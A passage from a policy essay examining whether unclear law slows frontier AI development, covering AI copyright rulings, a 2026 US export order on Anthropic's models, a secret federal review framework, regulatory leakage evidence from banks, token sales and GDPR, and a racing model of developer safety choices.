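| Kadrey v. Meta, California, June 2025 | Meta's training was fair use because the authors had not shown that it harmed their market | Meta won on the training claim |
| GEMA v. OpenAI, Munich, November 2025 | A model that could reproduce song lyrics contained unlawful copies of them | OpenAI disputed the ruling |
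| New York Times v. OpenAI and Microsoft, New York, filed December 2023 | No ruling on fair use by May 2026 | OpenAI kept training and releasing models |

The two Californian judges ruled within days of each other in the same federal court, but reasoned differently. In the Anthropic case, William Alsup compared training on books to teaching a child to write, and saw no harm that copyright law should prevent. In the Meta case, Vince Chhabria thought a flood of machine-written books could harm authors enough to make training unlawful in many cases, but he ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence of such harm. The two opinions showed developers that they could win, but not what other authors would have to prove to defeat them.

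*Bartz* also shows how widely possible penalties can range. US law lets a court award between $750 and $150,000 for each work if the infringement was deliberate. The settlement covered about 480,000 books, so Anthropic could have owed from $360 million to $72 billion. It paid about $3,000 a book and agreed to destroy the pirated files.

The Anthropic ruling was the first copyright ruling to cost an AI company heavily, and by May 2026 it was still the only one. It concerned how Anthropic had obtained the books, so it left developers free to train on copies they had bought. Anthropic had begun buying books in 2024, before the lawsuit. It bought millions of printed copies, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. Other developers have signed licences with news publishers. Legal risk seems to have led developers to pay for more of their training text.

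The settlement payment did not slow Anthropic for long. In September 2025, the month it disclosed the terms, the company announced $13 billion of new investment. By the third quarter of 2026, it was spending several times the settlement amount on computing and infrastructure every three months.

Smaller companies have been less able to absorb the cost. Ross, the legal research start-up, closed four years before a judge decided that it had broken the law. The music generators Suno and Udio both settled with major record companies in late 2025 and agreed to move to licensed music. Three large companies dominate the music industry and can sue together and negotiate one deal, whereas the rights to books and web pages belong to millions of people. A start-up that depends on one kind of protected work can therefore face something close to a prohibition, while a frontier developer that trains on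 text of every kind can do without any single owner's work.

No leading developer of general-purpose models has announced that it stopped training because of the suits. Wilf-Townsend argues that the slowness of the courts makes a halt less and less likely. When the law could reasonably go either way, judges will hesitate to choose the reading that ruins an industry, and the industry grows each year they wait. In the first three months of 2026, the *New York Times* case moved from a request for records of Microsoft's chatbot (docket entry 1,082) to a dispute about questioning an expert witness (entry 1,266), while Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to nearly $20 billion.

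If this is right, developers will face less legal risk even while the question stays officially open. The prediction could be wrong, since an appeal court might accept Chhabria's argument about flooded markets, and the *Bartz* settlement shows that a single ruling can be expensive. So far, six years of AI copyright litigation have closed a small company and redirected some spending, but have not visibly delayed a frontier model.

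### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

The American government acted much faster. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its most powerful public model. The next day a well-known figure on X published a *jailbreak*, a way around a model's safeguards against dangerous output. On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, the more capable cybersecurity model on which Anthropic had built it. By several accounts, this was the first export control on particular AI models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*). Earlier controls had covered chips and other hardware.

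The order applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad. Anthropic runs its models as a shared cloud service and could not easily sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. The company called the order disproportionate.

The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June, and access began to return the next day, after customers had been without the models for 19 days. In exchange, Anthropic promised to tell the government about malicious activity, to search for security weaknesses and repair them, and to contribute to standards for later models, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

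The order is not a clear example of either legal uncertainty or an explicit pause. Its scope was clear, as in an explicit pause, but it restricted the use of finished models, not training. It was unclear what would trigger such an order or end it. Other developers learned that a jailbreak posted on social media could take a model off the market within days, but not how serious the jailbreak had to be.

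The order's effect on development was probably small. At the rate Anthropic was earning in March, 19 days of revenue from all its products would come to about $1 billion, and the order covered only two models. Chips that had been serving those models could also do other work in the meantime, including research. Under the AI Futures Project's version of a pause, by contrast, companies could serve customers but not improve their models. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the quarter that began the day access returned.

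A longer order might have slowed development more. American export law generally treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, and AI companies employ many foreign researchers. An order that denied those employees access to a company's best model for a year could slow work on its successor. But such an order would be a clear prohibition, and a developer could challenge it in court.

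Earlier that year, the Department of Defense labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company sued. A federal judge quickly blocked the label. Wilf-Townsend calls this an unusually fast form of relief and thinks the label would have done lasting damage if the case had moved at the usual pace. Slow courts helped developers in the copyright cases, because training could continue while the cases were pending, but they would have hurt Anthropic here, because the label would have stayed in force.

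### A review framework that few people have seen

In the same month, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that called for a voluntary framework for reviewing powerful models before release. Officials finished the framework by their 1 August deadline but did not publish it. CBS News reported on 10 September that it was still secret, and it remained so in mid-October.

The White House showed the framework to a selected group of technology companies and generally left out smaller firms and developers of open-weight models. In September more than 25 organizations from the left and the right asked the government to publish it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, describes their complaint that secrecy entrenches the largest laboratories while everyone else works without knowing what the framework contains.

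Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, in which a developer may release a model only after the government agrees. The framework does not formally require this. But a company that had watched the government shut off Fable 5 would risk a similar order if it declined a review and then released a model that alarmed officials, which could make voluntary review compulsory in practice.

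Companies outside the selected group cannot tell what the framework requires or whether it applies to them, so they face two of the four kinds of uncertainty that Baker and Raskolnikov describe. Conner also asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, a developer could face contradictory demands, because the EU's AI Office can request access to a model for testing.

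The secret text may also determine how long a review can delay a release. As with American drug approval, much depends on whether a company may go ahead if officials are late, and outsiders do not know whether the framework allows this.

It is hard to say which releases the framework has delayed. A company that holds a model back for a few weeks while officials test it has no obvious reason to announce it, and outsiders cannot see a delay if the model had no public launch date. Meta released Muse Wonder ten weeks after officials completed the framework, so any delay was too short to stop new frontier models from appearing. The government clearly interrupted only two releases in 2026, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and it used the export order to do so.

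If the framework slows anyone, it may be the companies behind the frontier. The largest developers have read the terms of the review and can prepare for it. A smaller rival has to guess, and might spend months on safeguards that nobody will ask for or release a model without knowing whether its safeguards are sufficient. That would extend the leaders' lead without delaying more capable models. GovAI thinks American security policy may now be a bigger obstacle than regulation to Europeans who want frontier models. It cites the export order and the release of models such as GPT-5.5 Cyber and Claude Mythos only to selected organizations.

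### Spending and speed in 2026

Frontier AI companies have increased their spending. If legal doubt had seriously slowed development, they would probably be spending less or progressing more slowly. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned capital spending for 2026 that would rank as the world's 25th-largest economy, between Sweden and Argentina, in Wilf-Townsend's comparison. Much of that money buys reusable chips and data centres, so it is weak evidence about how the companies view the law, but it does rule out a general retreat.

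Progress has also accelerated by one important measure, *pretraining loss*. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text. Loss measures how poor the predictions are, so lower is better. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of its successive base models on a test made of its own code. From these figures METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size, data and computing power, would have suggested a slowdown.

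The figures come from one company and one kind of text, and loss does not measure everything a model can do. Even so, progress sped up during a period that included unresolved copyright suits, the AI Act's first year and the June export order. These pressures did not prevent the acceleration, though progress might have been faster without them.

Nobody can measure how much faster frontier AI would have developed under clear law, because there is no comparison case. GovAI could study late releases because a company can sell a finished model in America in March and in Europe in May. But a company trains a frontier model once for the whole world, so researchers can't compare OpenAI with an otherwise identical company working under settled copyright law.

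Every available comparison for measuring the effect of unclear law has problems. Chinese developers face different laws, but US export controls also limit their access to the best chips, so a difference in speed could come from either. Comparing the years before and after the first lawsuits fails because ChatGPT's success brought the lawsuits and the investment at about the same time. Among the American developers, Anthropic paid the largest copyright settlement and was the target of the export order, yet its spending grew rapidly. Its monthly sales also rose sharply, so legal caution could still have kept its spending well below what it would otherwise have been.

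A small slowdown from unclear law could easily go unnoticed. If legal work and caution reduced a developer's research computing by a tenth, the last milestone would come only about 18 days late over a year and a half, according to Gan's equations.

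## Whether the work moves to other countries

The fourth premise is that work deterred in one country does not reappear in another. If it does, legal pressure could slow American developers without delaying frontier AI.

*Regulatory arbitrage* is moving or restructuring an activity so that it falls under a laxer rule. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, give an example of restructuring. When the EU began regulating genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to change plants' DNA, because the law did not count the results as genetically modified. Syngenta and BASF responded by moving their crop research to North Carolina.

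*Leakage* is the share of the activity deterred in one place that reappears in another:

leakage = activity gained elsewhere ÷ activity lost at home

Suppose a rule leads developers to cancel 100 megawatts of data centres in the United States, and companies build 30 megawatts more abroad than they otherwise would have. Leakage is then 30 percent, and world capacity is 70 megawatts lower than it would have been. To measure leakage, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without the rule both at home and abroad, which few studies manage to do.

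Even if all the work moves to other countries, the move can cause some delay. A developer that had to stop training for six months while it moved would reach its next model up to six months late. But a developer with enough warning could keep training at home until the new site was ready.

### What makes leakage high or low

Leakage tends to be high when a business can move its assets cheaply, has a good alternative location, and faces a rule that applies only to activity inside the country. It tends to be low when the business depends on something other places lack, or when the rule applies to everything sold in the country, wherever it was made.

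Heavy industry is an example of low leakage. A cement works lasts for decades, and cement is expensive to transport relative to its value. Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion (2014) pooled 310 estimates from 25 studies of carbon prices adopted by only some countries. On average, leakage was 14 percent, so for every 100 tonnes of emissions avoided at home, about 14 tonnes appeared elsewhere. When the models included a charge on importers for the carbon in their goods, average leakage fell to 6 percent. The charge makes the rule depend on where companies sell as well as where they produce. The EU introduced such a charge in January 2026.

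These estimates come from economic simulations. Abiri cites a review of research on actual outcomes, which also found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness.

### Banks

Banks can move money far more easily than a manufacturer can move a cement works. *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows* (Houston, Lin and Ma, 2012) tracked the loans and other assets that banks from 26 countries held in 120 others from 1996 to 2007. It compared the growth of these holdings with surveys of how strictly each country regulated its banks, controlling for differences such as income, distance and language.

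Bank money tended to flow from strictly regulated countries to lightly regulated ones. Holdings grew 2.25 percentage points a year faster in the country with the fewest restrictions on banks' activities than in the country with the most, compared with an average growth rate of 2.89 percent. Over ten years, that gap would make holdings about 25 percent larger. Large banks based in strict countries were also more likely to open subsidiaries in countries with lighter rules.

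The causation could run the other way, because a government may change its rules in response to money flowing in or out. Houston and colleagues tried to rule this out by predicting each country's rules from features such as its latitude and ethnic diversity, which they assumed had no direct effect on lending. The result held, but latitude and ethnic diversity may be related to lending in ways that don't involve the rules.

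Light regulation attracted much more money to developed countries and to those that protected property and lenders well than to countries with weak legal institutions. Where creditors' rights were one standard deviation stronger, holdings grew about 6 percentage points a year faster, more than twice the difference associated with restrictions on banks' activities. This partly supports Abiri's claim that investment flows toward regulated markets. Investors seem to want courts that enforce contracts, but among countries with such courts they prefer those with fewer rules for banks.

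The study cannot give a leakage rate, because it does not measure how much lending the strict rules prevented at home.

Rules at home can also affect how much risk a company takes abroad. In *When the cat's away the mice will play* (2013), Ongena, Popov and Udell studied lending by 155 banks to 9,613 firms in 16 countries, mostly in places where foreign banks dominated. They could not see which bank had refused which firm, so they matched firms to the banks with branches nearby. In the Czech Republic, for instance, they compared towns dominated by a subsidiary of the Belgian bank KBC with towns dominated by a subsidiary of Austria's Erste Group.

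Banks that faced tighter restrictions on their activities at home had lower lending standards abroad, especially if their home supervisors were less effective, according to a study summarized in *Does regulation at home affect bank risk-taking abroad?* (Popov 2012). Higher capital requirements at home had a similar but weaker effect, as did rules that made it easier for competitors to enter the home market. Strict rules alone therefore don't explain the pattern. The study suggests that banks may take more risk abroad when anything reduces their profits at home. Popov warned that curbing risk in one market may simply push it into another.

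This finding is less certain than the one on bank flows. An early draft, *Bank Risk-Taking Abroad* (2011), used a smaller sample and somewhat different measures of regulation, and concluded that lax rules at home were associated with riskier lending abroad.

Regulatory arbitrage is also not always harmful. Karolyi and Taboada found that buyers in cross-border bank takeovers tended to come from countries with stricter rules than those governing the banks they bought, and that share prices rose more on news of such takeovers. A careful developer that set up in a country with weak AI rules could similarly bring better practices with it.

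### Token sales after a US ruling

Software start-ups can move even more easily than banks. In 2017 many raised money through *initial coin offerings*, in which a company sells digital tokens over the internet to buyers around the world. In July that year the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) concluded in a report that the tokens sold by The DAO, an investment fund run by software, were securities. The SEC's reasoning suggested that many other token sales also had to comply with securities law.

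Sharma, Bhatt and Giri (2026), in *Regulatory Migration to Europe*, counted token sales by region and month from 2014 to 2021. After the July 2017 report, Europe's monthly count rose by about 14 more sales than the average for the other seven regions. The gap had not been widening before then. When they left out the main European centres for such sales, including Switzerland and Malta, Europe's extra increase was about 6 sales a month.

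The figure of 14 probably overstates the shift. Token sales were booming everywhere, and Europe started with about five times as many as the average region elsewhere, so it would have gained more sales than other regions even if all of them had grown at the same rate. Sales rose from 109 before the report to 1,008 afterwards in Europe, and from 145 to 1,014 in the rest of the world. If Europe had grown only as fast as everywhere else, it would have had about 760 sales after the report, about 250 fewer than it did. That difference is between four and five sales a month over four and a half years. Europe's share of the total rose from 43 to 50 percent. Sharma and colleagues report that the effect remains significant in models that allow for proportional growth, so there was probably some shift, but it was much smaller than the headline figure.

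The study also does not show that America lost sales. When Sharma and colleagues ran the same test for North America, the number of sales there had risen slightly more than the average elsewhere. America might have had even more sales without the SEC's report, but nobody knows how many, so the study cannot give a leakage rate. It also gives priority to where an issuer was registered when assigning sales to countries, although a team could register a company in Switzerland and keep working in California.

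The SEC's report made the law clearer. If issuers left because of it, they were avoiding a legal position they disliked, and the earlier uncertainty had not driven them away. Token sellers also had no factories or data centres to leave behind.

### Clinical trials

Drug companies can run trials in one country and sell the drug in another. A 2001 EU directive set common rules for trials, which member states began applying in 2004. The European Commission reported in 2012 that the average delay before a trial could start had risen by 90 percent, to 152 days. Applications to run trials in the EU fell by 25 percent between 2007 and 2011. The Commission accepted that the directive was not the only cause, since companies were also cutting costs.

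American companies were moving trials abroad as well. Seth Glickman and colleagues (2009, *New England Journal of Medicine*) examined 509 late-stage trials sponsored by the 20 largest US drug companies. About a third were run entirely outside the United States, and more than half of all the trial sites were abroad. Glickman and colleagues listed bureaucratic rules in wealthy countries as one reason, but companies also saved a great deal of money and found patients faster. How much each reason mattered can't be determined from the number of trials and sites abroad.

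A company that moved a drug trial abroad still had to meet the FDA's standards if it wanted to sell the drug in America, because the agency accepted foreign data only from trials that met them.

Supervision was weaker abroad, however. In 2010 the US health department's inspector general reported that 80 percent of the applications the FDA approved in 2008 contained data from foreign trials. The agency had inspected 1.9 percent of the American trial sites and 0.7 percent of the foreign ones. A country can therefore keep control of a product while knowing less about how companies developed it. The same could happen if an AI developer trained its models abroad and sold them at home.

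### Where the chips, power, staff and customers are

Frontier AI partly resembles token sales, because a trained model is a file that a company can send anywhere in hours. It also has something in common with cement, since the data centre that produced the model is a large industrial plant.

Most of these plants are in the United States. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Konstantin Pilz, James Sanders and colleagues, 2025) lists about 500 large clusters of AI chips. About 75 percent of their computing power was in the United States, 15 percent in China and 10 percent in all other countries. These shares are approximate because the list covers a minority of the world's AI computing. *You Can't Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty* (Toma, 2026) also puts the American share at roughly three quarters, and reports that private investment in AI is nearly ten times as large in the United States as in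 the EU.

An American developer that wanted to leave at once would therefore find too little spare computing outside the United States and China. It would have to ship its chips abroad or build new data centres there. Chips are small and valuable enough to send by air, but they need buildings with cooling and a lot of electricity. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI installed 100,000 chips in Memphis, Tennessee, in 122 days. It used an empty factory and brought in gas turbines for much of the power. Waiting for a new grid connection can take several years.

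Countries with large data centre industries have an advantage in this respect. The International Energy Agency estimated that the United States accounted for 45 percent of the electricity used by data centres worldwide in 2024, compared with 25 percent for China and 15 percent for Europe.

Developers do not have to move their existing data centres, though, because they are adding new ones so quickly. In Gan's scenario a developer's computing power doubles every six months. At that rate, three quarters of the computing it will have in a year is not yet running. If foreign sites had enough power, a developer that sent all its new chips abroad could have most of its computing there within a year, without closing anything at home.

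The US government would have influence over any such move. US export rules require a licence to send the most advanced chips to many countries, including the United Arab Emirates, where OpenAI announced a large data centre project in 2025. The rules have generally let chips go to western Europe without a licence, but the government could change that. Toma argues that a company could move its offices and staff to Europe and still depend on American chips and cloud services, so the US government would still have influence over the company. American companies hold about 70 percent of Europe's cloud market.

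Staff can move faster than data centres and don't have to work near them. DeepMind began in London in 2010 and joined Google in 2014 (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, *From Turing to Tomorrow*, 2025). DeepMind's headquarters are still in London, although Google has data centres around the world. A developer could therefore escape a rule about people by moving only its researchers, or a rule about data centres by moving only its training runs.

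Most customers would stay where they are if AI development moved abroad. A company that trained its models in Norway would still want to sell them in America, and American law would apply to those sales.

### Which laws a developer can escape by training elsewhere

Some laws apply because of where a company trains its model, and others because of where it sells the result or whose data it uses.

| Law | What brings a developer under it | Would training elsewhere avoid it? |
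|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Putting a model on the EU market | No |
| EU data protection law | Being established in the EU, or offering services to people there | Usually not |
| US copyright law | Copying or distributing protected work in the United States | Partly; American sales of output that reproduces the work would still be covered |
| British copyright law | Copying in Britain, or dealing there in unlawful copies | Largely, on current rulings |
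| US export controls | Sending controlled chips or technology abroad, or giving foreign nationals access | No, and moving could itself require a licence |

Under British copyright law, the place of training can matter a great deal. The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, a London company, for training an image generator on Getty's photographs. During the trial in 2025, Getty dropped its main claim over training because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in Britain. The judge then rejected Getty's argument that the model was itself an unlawful copy, and Getty sought to appeal.

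Japan has allowed companies to copy copyrighted works for data analysis since 2019, within limits, and Singapore passed a similar exception in 2021. American developers worried about copyright suits at home could have moved their copying to either country, but no leading one is known to have done so. Moving would not have removed a company's liability for pirated books already on its servers, and most of the chips were in America.

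The EU designed its AI Act to limit this kind of move. Yew and colleagues explain that the Act covers foreign providers if they put a system or model on the EU market, and can also cover a foreign system if people in the EU use its output. A foreign provider may have to appoint a representative in the EU. The Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting EU copyright law, and its preamble says this applies wherever the training took place.

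Yew and colleagues nonetheless expect companies to try to get around the Act by obeying its wording while defeating its purpose. A company might use the exemptions for scientific research or open-source models, or add a person to approve a system's decisions and argue that the system is not autonomous. They found little documented avoidance, which is unsurprising because the law was still taking effect when they wrote.

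Not every government can rely on access to its market in this way. Ritchie and colleagues note that Britain lacks the EU's power to shape markets. If Britain set costly conditions on selling models there, developers would lose less by staying out of Britain than by staying out of the EU.

Developers can't easily escape rules about sales by moving, but these rules leave them largely free to train models for their own use. Rules about training affect development directly, though a developer may be able to avoid them by training elsewhere. Few of the laws now troubling developers apply to training wherever it happens. Export controls come closest, because they restrict the movement of chips.

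### Threats to leave, and an offer from Austria

Companies have threatened to leave more often than they have left. In May 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, Sam Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave, and it has since opened several European offices. The final law may have been easier to comply with than the draft Altman criticized, so OpenAI's decision to stay does not prove that the threat was empty. Abiri cites the episode in arguing that companies and governments use fear of falling behind to resist regulation.

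In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill to make developers of the largest models guard against catastrophic harm. OpenAI warned that it could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied that it would cover any developer doing business in California, so moving a headquarters would not exempt a company from it. The governor vetoed the bill but signed a narrower law on frontier AI in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic still have their headquarters in San Francisco.

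Both companies were warning about rules that might come, but in June 2026 Austria tried to attract Anthropic because of an order the US had already issued. After the US export order led Anthropic to switch off its two best models, Austria's state secretary for digitalization, Alexander Pröll, wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology. *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he proposed exploring Anthropic's "strategic establishment and participation" in the EU. Pröll listed legal certainty first among the things Europe could offer, ahead of market access and capital.

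The letter did not say how this would work, and Pröll acknowledged that people would doubt it was possible. Anthropic did not immediately respond, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* (2026). The Austrian government released the letter on 28 June, and Washington withdrew the export controls two days later. Knudsen (2026), in *USA åpner opp for Anthropic igjen*, a Norwegian news report published the next day, also questioned how realistic the idea was. Anthropic has not announced a move.

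The order itself would have been an obstacle to moving abroad, because Anthropic could hardly have handed the two models to a European subsidiary with European staff. It would probably have had to leave its best work behind or wait for the government to lift the restriction that had made it want to move.

Austria's offer still has some significance. Toma points out that Pröll was presenting Europe's rules as an attraction, after critics had long presented them as a reason for AI companies to stay away. The banking evidence suggests that reliable law does attract business. But even with the most predictable AI law in the world, Europe would need far more chips and power before it could host a frontier developer's training.

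### Companies that did move

The clearest examples of work moving abroad come from Chinese companies. US export controls stopped them from buying the best American chips for use in China, but generally allowed them to rent those chips in other countries. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in Southeast Asian data centres owned by non-Chinese companies.

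Moving the data can be simple. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that in March 2025 four engineers from a Chinese company flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur, each carrying 15 hard drives of training data in a suitcase. The company had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre.

These cases show that developers can move training runs abroad within months, without moving their researchers, when somebody else has already built the data centre. An American frontier developer would find this harder because it needs far more chips than most foreign data centres have. This obstacle will weaken if companies keep building large data centres in the Gulf, Europe and Southeast Asia.

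Smaller companies can also move their offices. In 2025 the Chinese start-up behind Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks for its users, moved its headquarters and core engineers to Singapore. Press reports linked the move to US restrictions on investment in Chinese AI. Manus ran on other companies' models, so the start-up had no large training clusters to leave behind.

Like the token sellers, Alibaba and ByteDance were responding to definite restrictions. They knew which chips they could not buy and that renting them in Malaysia was usually allowed. Doubt about a future ruling gives a company less reason to move, because the ruling may be favourable and the law in the new country may change too. Some companies hedge by preparing a site in another country while staying where they are. An American developer that built its next data centre abroad for cheaper power would gain the same protection,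 and outsiders could not tell whether the law had influenced the choice.

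## Whether less careful developers take over

The fifth premise is that less careful developers do not take over the work that the law discourages. They can take it over even if no work moves abroad, because the same law burdens some companies more than others. Unclear liability weighs most on companies with assets and reputations to lose. Small companies have fewer sales to spread compliance costs over, so those costs burden them most. Neither pressure necessarily favours careful developers.

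### Developers who could not pay

Suppose releasing a model would earn its developer $80 million and carry a 1 percent chance of causing $20 billion of harm. The law is unclear, and the developer sees a 50 percent chance that a court would make it pay for the harm. A company worth $100 billion has an expected liability of $100 million, so it holds the model back. A start-up worth $500 million can't lose more than it has, so its expected liability is only $2.5 million and it releases the model.

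Economists call a company *judgment-proof* if it could not pay the damages it might owe. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked which AI developers could survive a $20 billion claim, about the most that commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Smaller start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. The survival of OpenAI and Anthropic would have depended on investors putting in more money after the judgment. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $2 billion then and had grown nearly tenfold by March 2026, so the leading developers now have much more to lose in court.

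Texas oil drilling offers evidence of this effect. In 2001 the state began requiring drillers to insure against damage they could not pay for themselves, and insurers set premiums partly by each driller's safety record. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) compared small and large companies before and after the change. Small drillers broke water protection rules noticeably less often once they needed insurance, while large drillers' record hardly changed. Many small drillers cut production, and those with the worst environmental records left the market, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). Most of the production they gave up went to larger firms with better records.

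Before 2001, then, bankruptcy protection had kept some careless drillers in business. The insurance rule had the opposite effect because it set a definite requirement that applied before any accident. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, proposes a similar mandate for catastrophic AI risks, which ordinary policies mostly exclude. Such a mandate could work for developers that sell in the United States, but it would do little about a developer abroad that publishes its model for anyone to download.

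Large companies can also push risk onto small ones. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, studied industries where workers might fall ill decades after exposure to a dangerous substance. They argued that companies avoided the eventual claims by handing hazardous tasks to separate firms, and found that more small firms entered risky industries as liability grew. That pattern is only suggestive, because ordinary market forces can also draw in new firms as liability grows, even if all of them can pay their debts. A large AI company could similarly let a thinly funded partner release a risky product built on its model.

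Legal fees alone closed the legal research start-up Ross, so a lawsuit can shut down a small developer that the threat of enormous damages would not have deterred. A Chinese developer with few American assets has less to fear from lawsuits or damages, because American judgments are hard to collect in China.

### Small firms under Europe's data protection law

Much of the cost of compliance doesn't depend on a company's size. MIT Sloan cites estimates that complying with the GDPR costs small and midsize companies $1.7 million and larger ones as much as $70 million. The $1.7 million would be 3.4 percent of sales for a company with sales of $50 million, while the $70 million would be 0.35 percent for one with sales of $20 billion.

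The GDPR took effect in May 2018, two years after the EU adopted it. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman studied its effect on venture investment, using data from January 2014 to April 2019. INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021) reports their finding that monthly deals in EU ventures fell by 26.1 percent relative to American ones after the law took effect. The fall was 30.3 percent for companies up to three years old and about 31 percent for those that relied more on data. A comparison with the rest of the world gave similar results, and the effect was largest in the first six months.

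Some of this fall seems to reflect legal uncertainty as well as cost. The GDPR relies partly on general principles that courts had barely tested in 2018, and national regulators could read them differently. *GDPR and the Localness of Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2019) separated deals by where the lead investor was based. Relative to the United States, deals fell by 22.2 percent when the investor came from outside the EU, 15.8 percent when it came from another EU country and 12.1 percent when it came from the start-up's own country. A start-up pays the same compliance costs whoever funds it, but a distant investor knows less about how the local regulator will behave.

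American investors may also have had better opportunities at home. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) partly addresses this by also comparing industries that depend heavily on data with others. In the data-dependent European industries, funding rounds with American but no European investors fell by a relative 19.2 percent.

The largest estimates come from mobile apps. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and the rate at which new apps appeared fell by 47.2 percent. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year fell almost as steeply, so the loss, as with Peltzman's missing drugs, seems to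 have included products that people wanted.

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) think that Google itself removed many of the missing apps. Google announced in December 2017 that apps would have to meet newer technical standards, and it was also removing apps without privacy policies. On one day in March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR took effect, its store lost 116,654 apps. Apple's store lost only about a tenth of its apps in the quarters after the law took effect, and had already been shrinking at a similar rate.

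Apple's store is also an imperfect comparison, because its developers pay a yearly fee and it therefore probably had fewer neglected apps to lose. But the Oxford criticism is strong enough that a third is almost certainly too high an estimate of the law's own effect.

Janßen and colleagues' survey of 650 German app developers avoids the problem of Google's purge. One in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch one. Far more developers named administrative burdens as a challenge of complying (85 percent) than named not knowing the regulation's details (36 percent). They could give several answers, so the figures don't show how much of the effect came from burden and how much from uncertainty.

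### Who gained from it

Website owners also became more selective about the outside vendors they use to place advertisements, count visitors and host videos, many of which handle personal data. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, visited more than 27,000 sites repeatedly during 2018 as if from France. A week after the GDPR took effect, the sites used 15 percent fewer vendors. They were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, so the vendor market became 17 percent more concentrated, mainly to the benefit of Google and Facebook.

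By the end of the year, the number of vendors had returned to its earlier level. So had concentration, except in advertising, which remained 6.3 percent more concentrated. Regulators issued no fines in this industry until late 2020, so websites may have learned that they had little to fear. Vendor use had also been growing for years, which would hide part of any lasting effect.

The GDPR evidence mainly concerns companies far smaller than a frontier AI developer. Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues estimate in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* that the law raised the cost of data for EU firms by 22 percent but their total production costs by only 0.1 to 0.6 percent, because their production depends much less on data than on computing. Frontier developers also spend far more on computing than on legal compliance. A rule that costs each of them $70 million would barely change their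 plans, but it could stop a start-up from challenging them.

Compliance burden therefore does little to delay frontier development, and it can strengthen the companies already at the frontier. The same pattern appeared in medical devices, where small firms entered once approval became cheaper, and smaller AI developers make the same complaint about the unpublished US review framework. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, a set of short fictional scenes, describes more extreme outcomes. In one scene, a law requiring a licence for models trained with a lot of computing power eliminates open-weight models and gives three companies a monopoly, whose profits pay for still faster progress. In another, the United States shuts down its laboratories and researchers regroup in countries that care less about safety. The scenes are deliberate exaggerations, but the GDPR studies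 give some support to the first and much less to the second.

### What a closer rival does to a leader's care

Legal pressure on a careful leader could also make that leader less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how, using a simple mathematical model. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c − s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

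Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that the teams know one another's capabilities and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can win only by choosing a level below *s* − Δ. Winning is then worth slightly less than *s* − Δ to the runner-up, because that is the chance that its AI would work safely. Losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The runner-up therefore stops trying to overtake when

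*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

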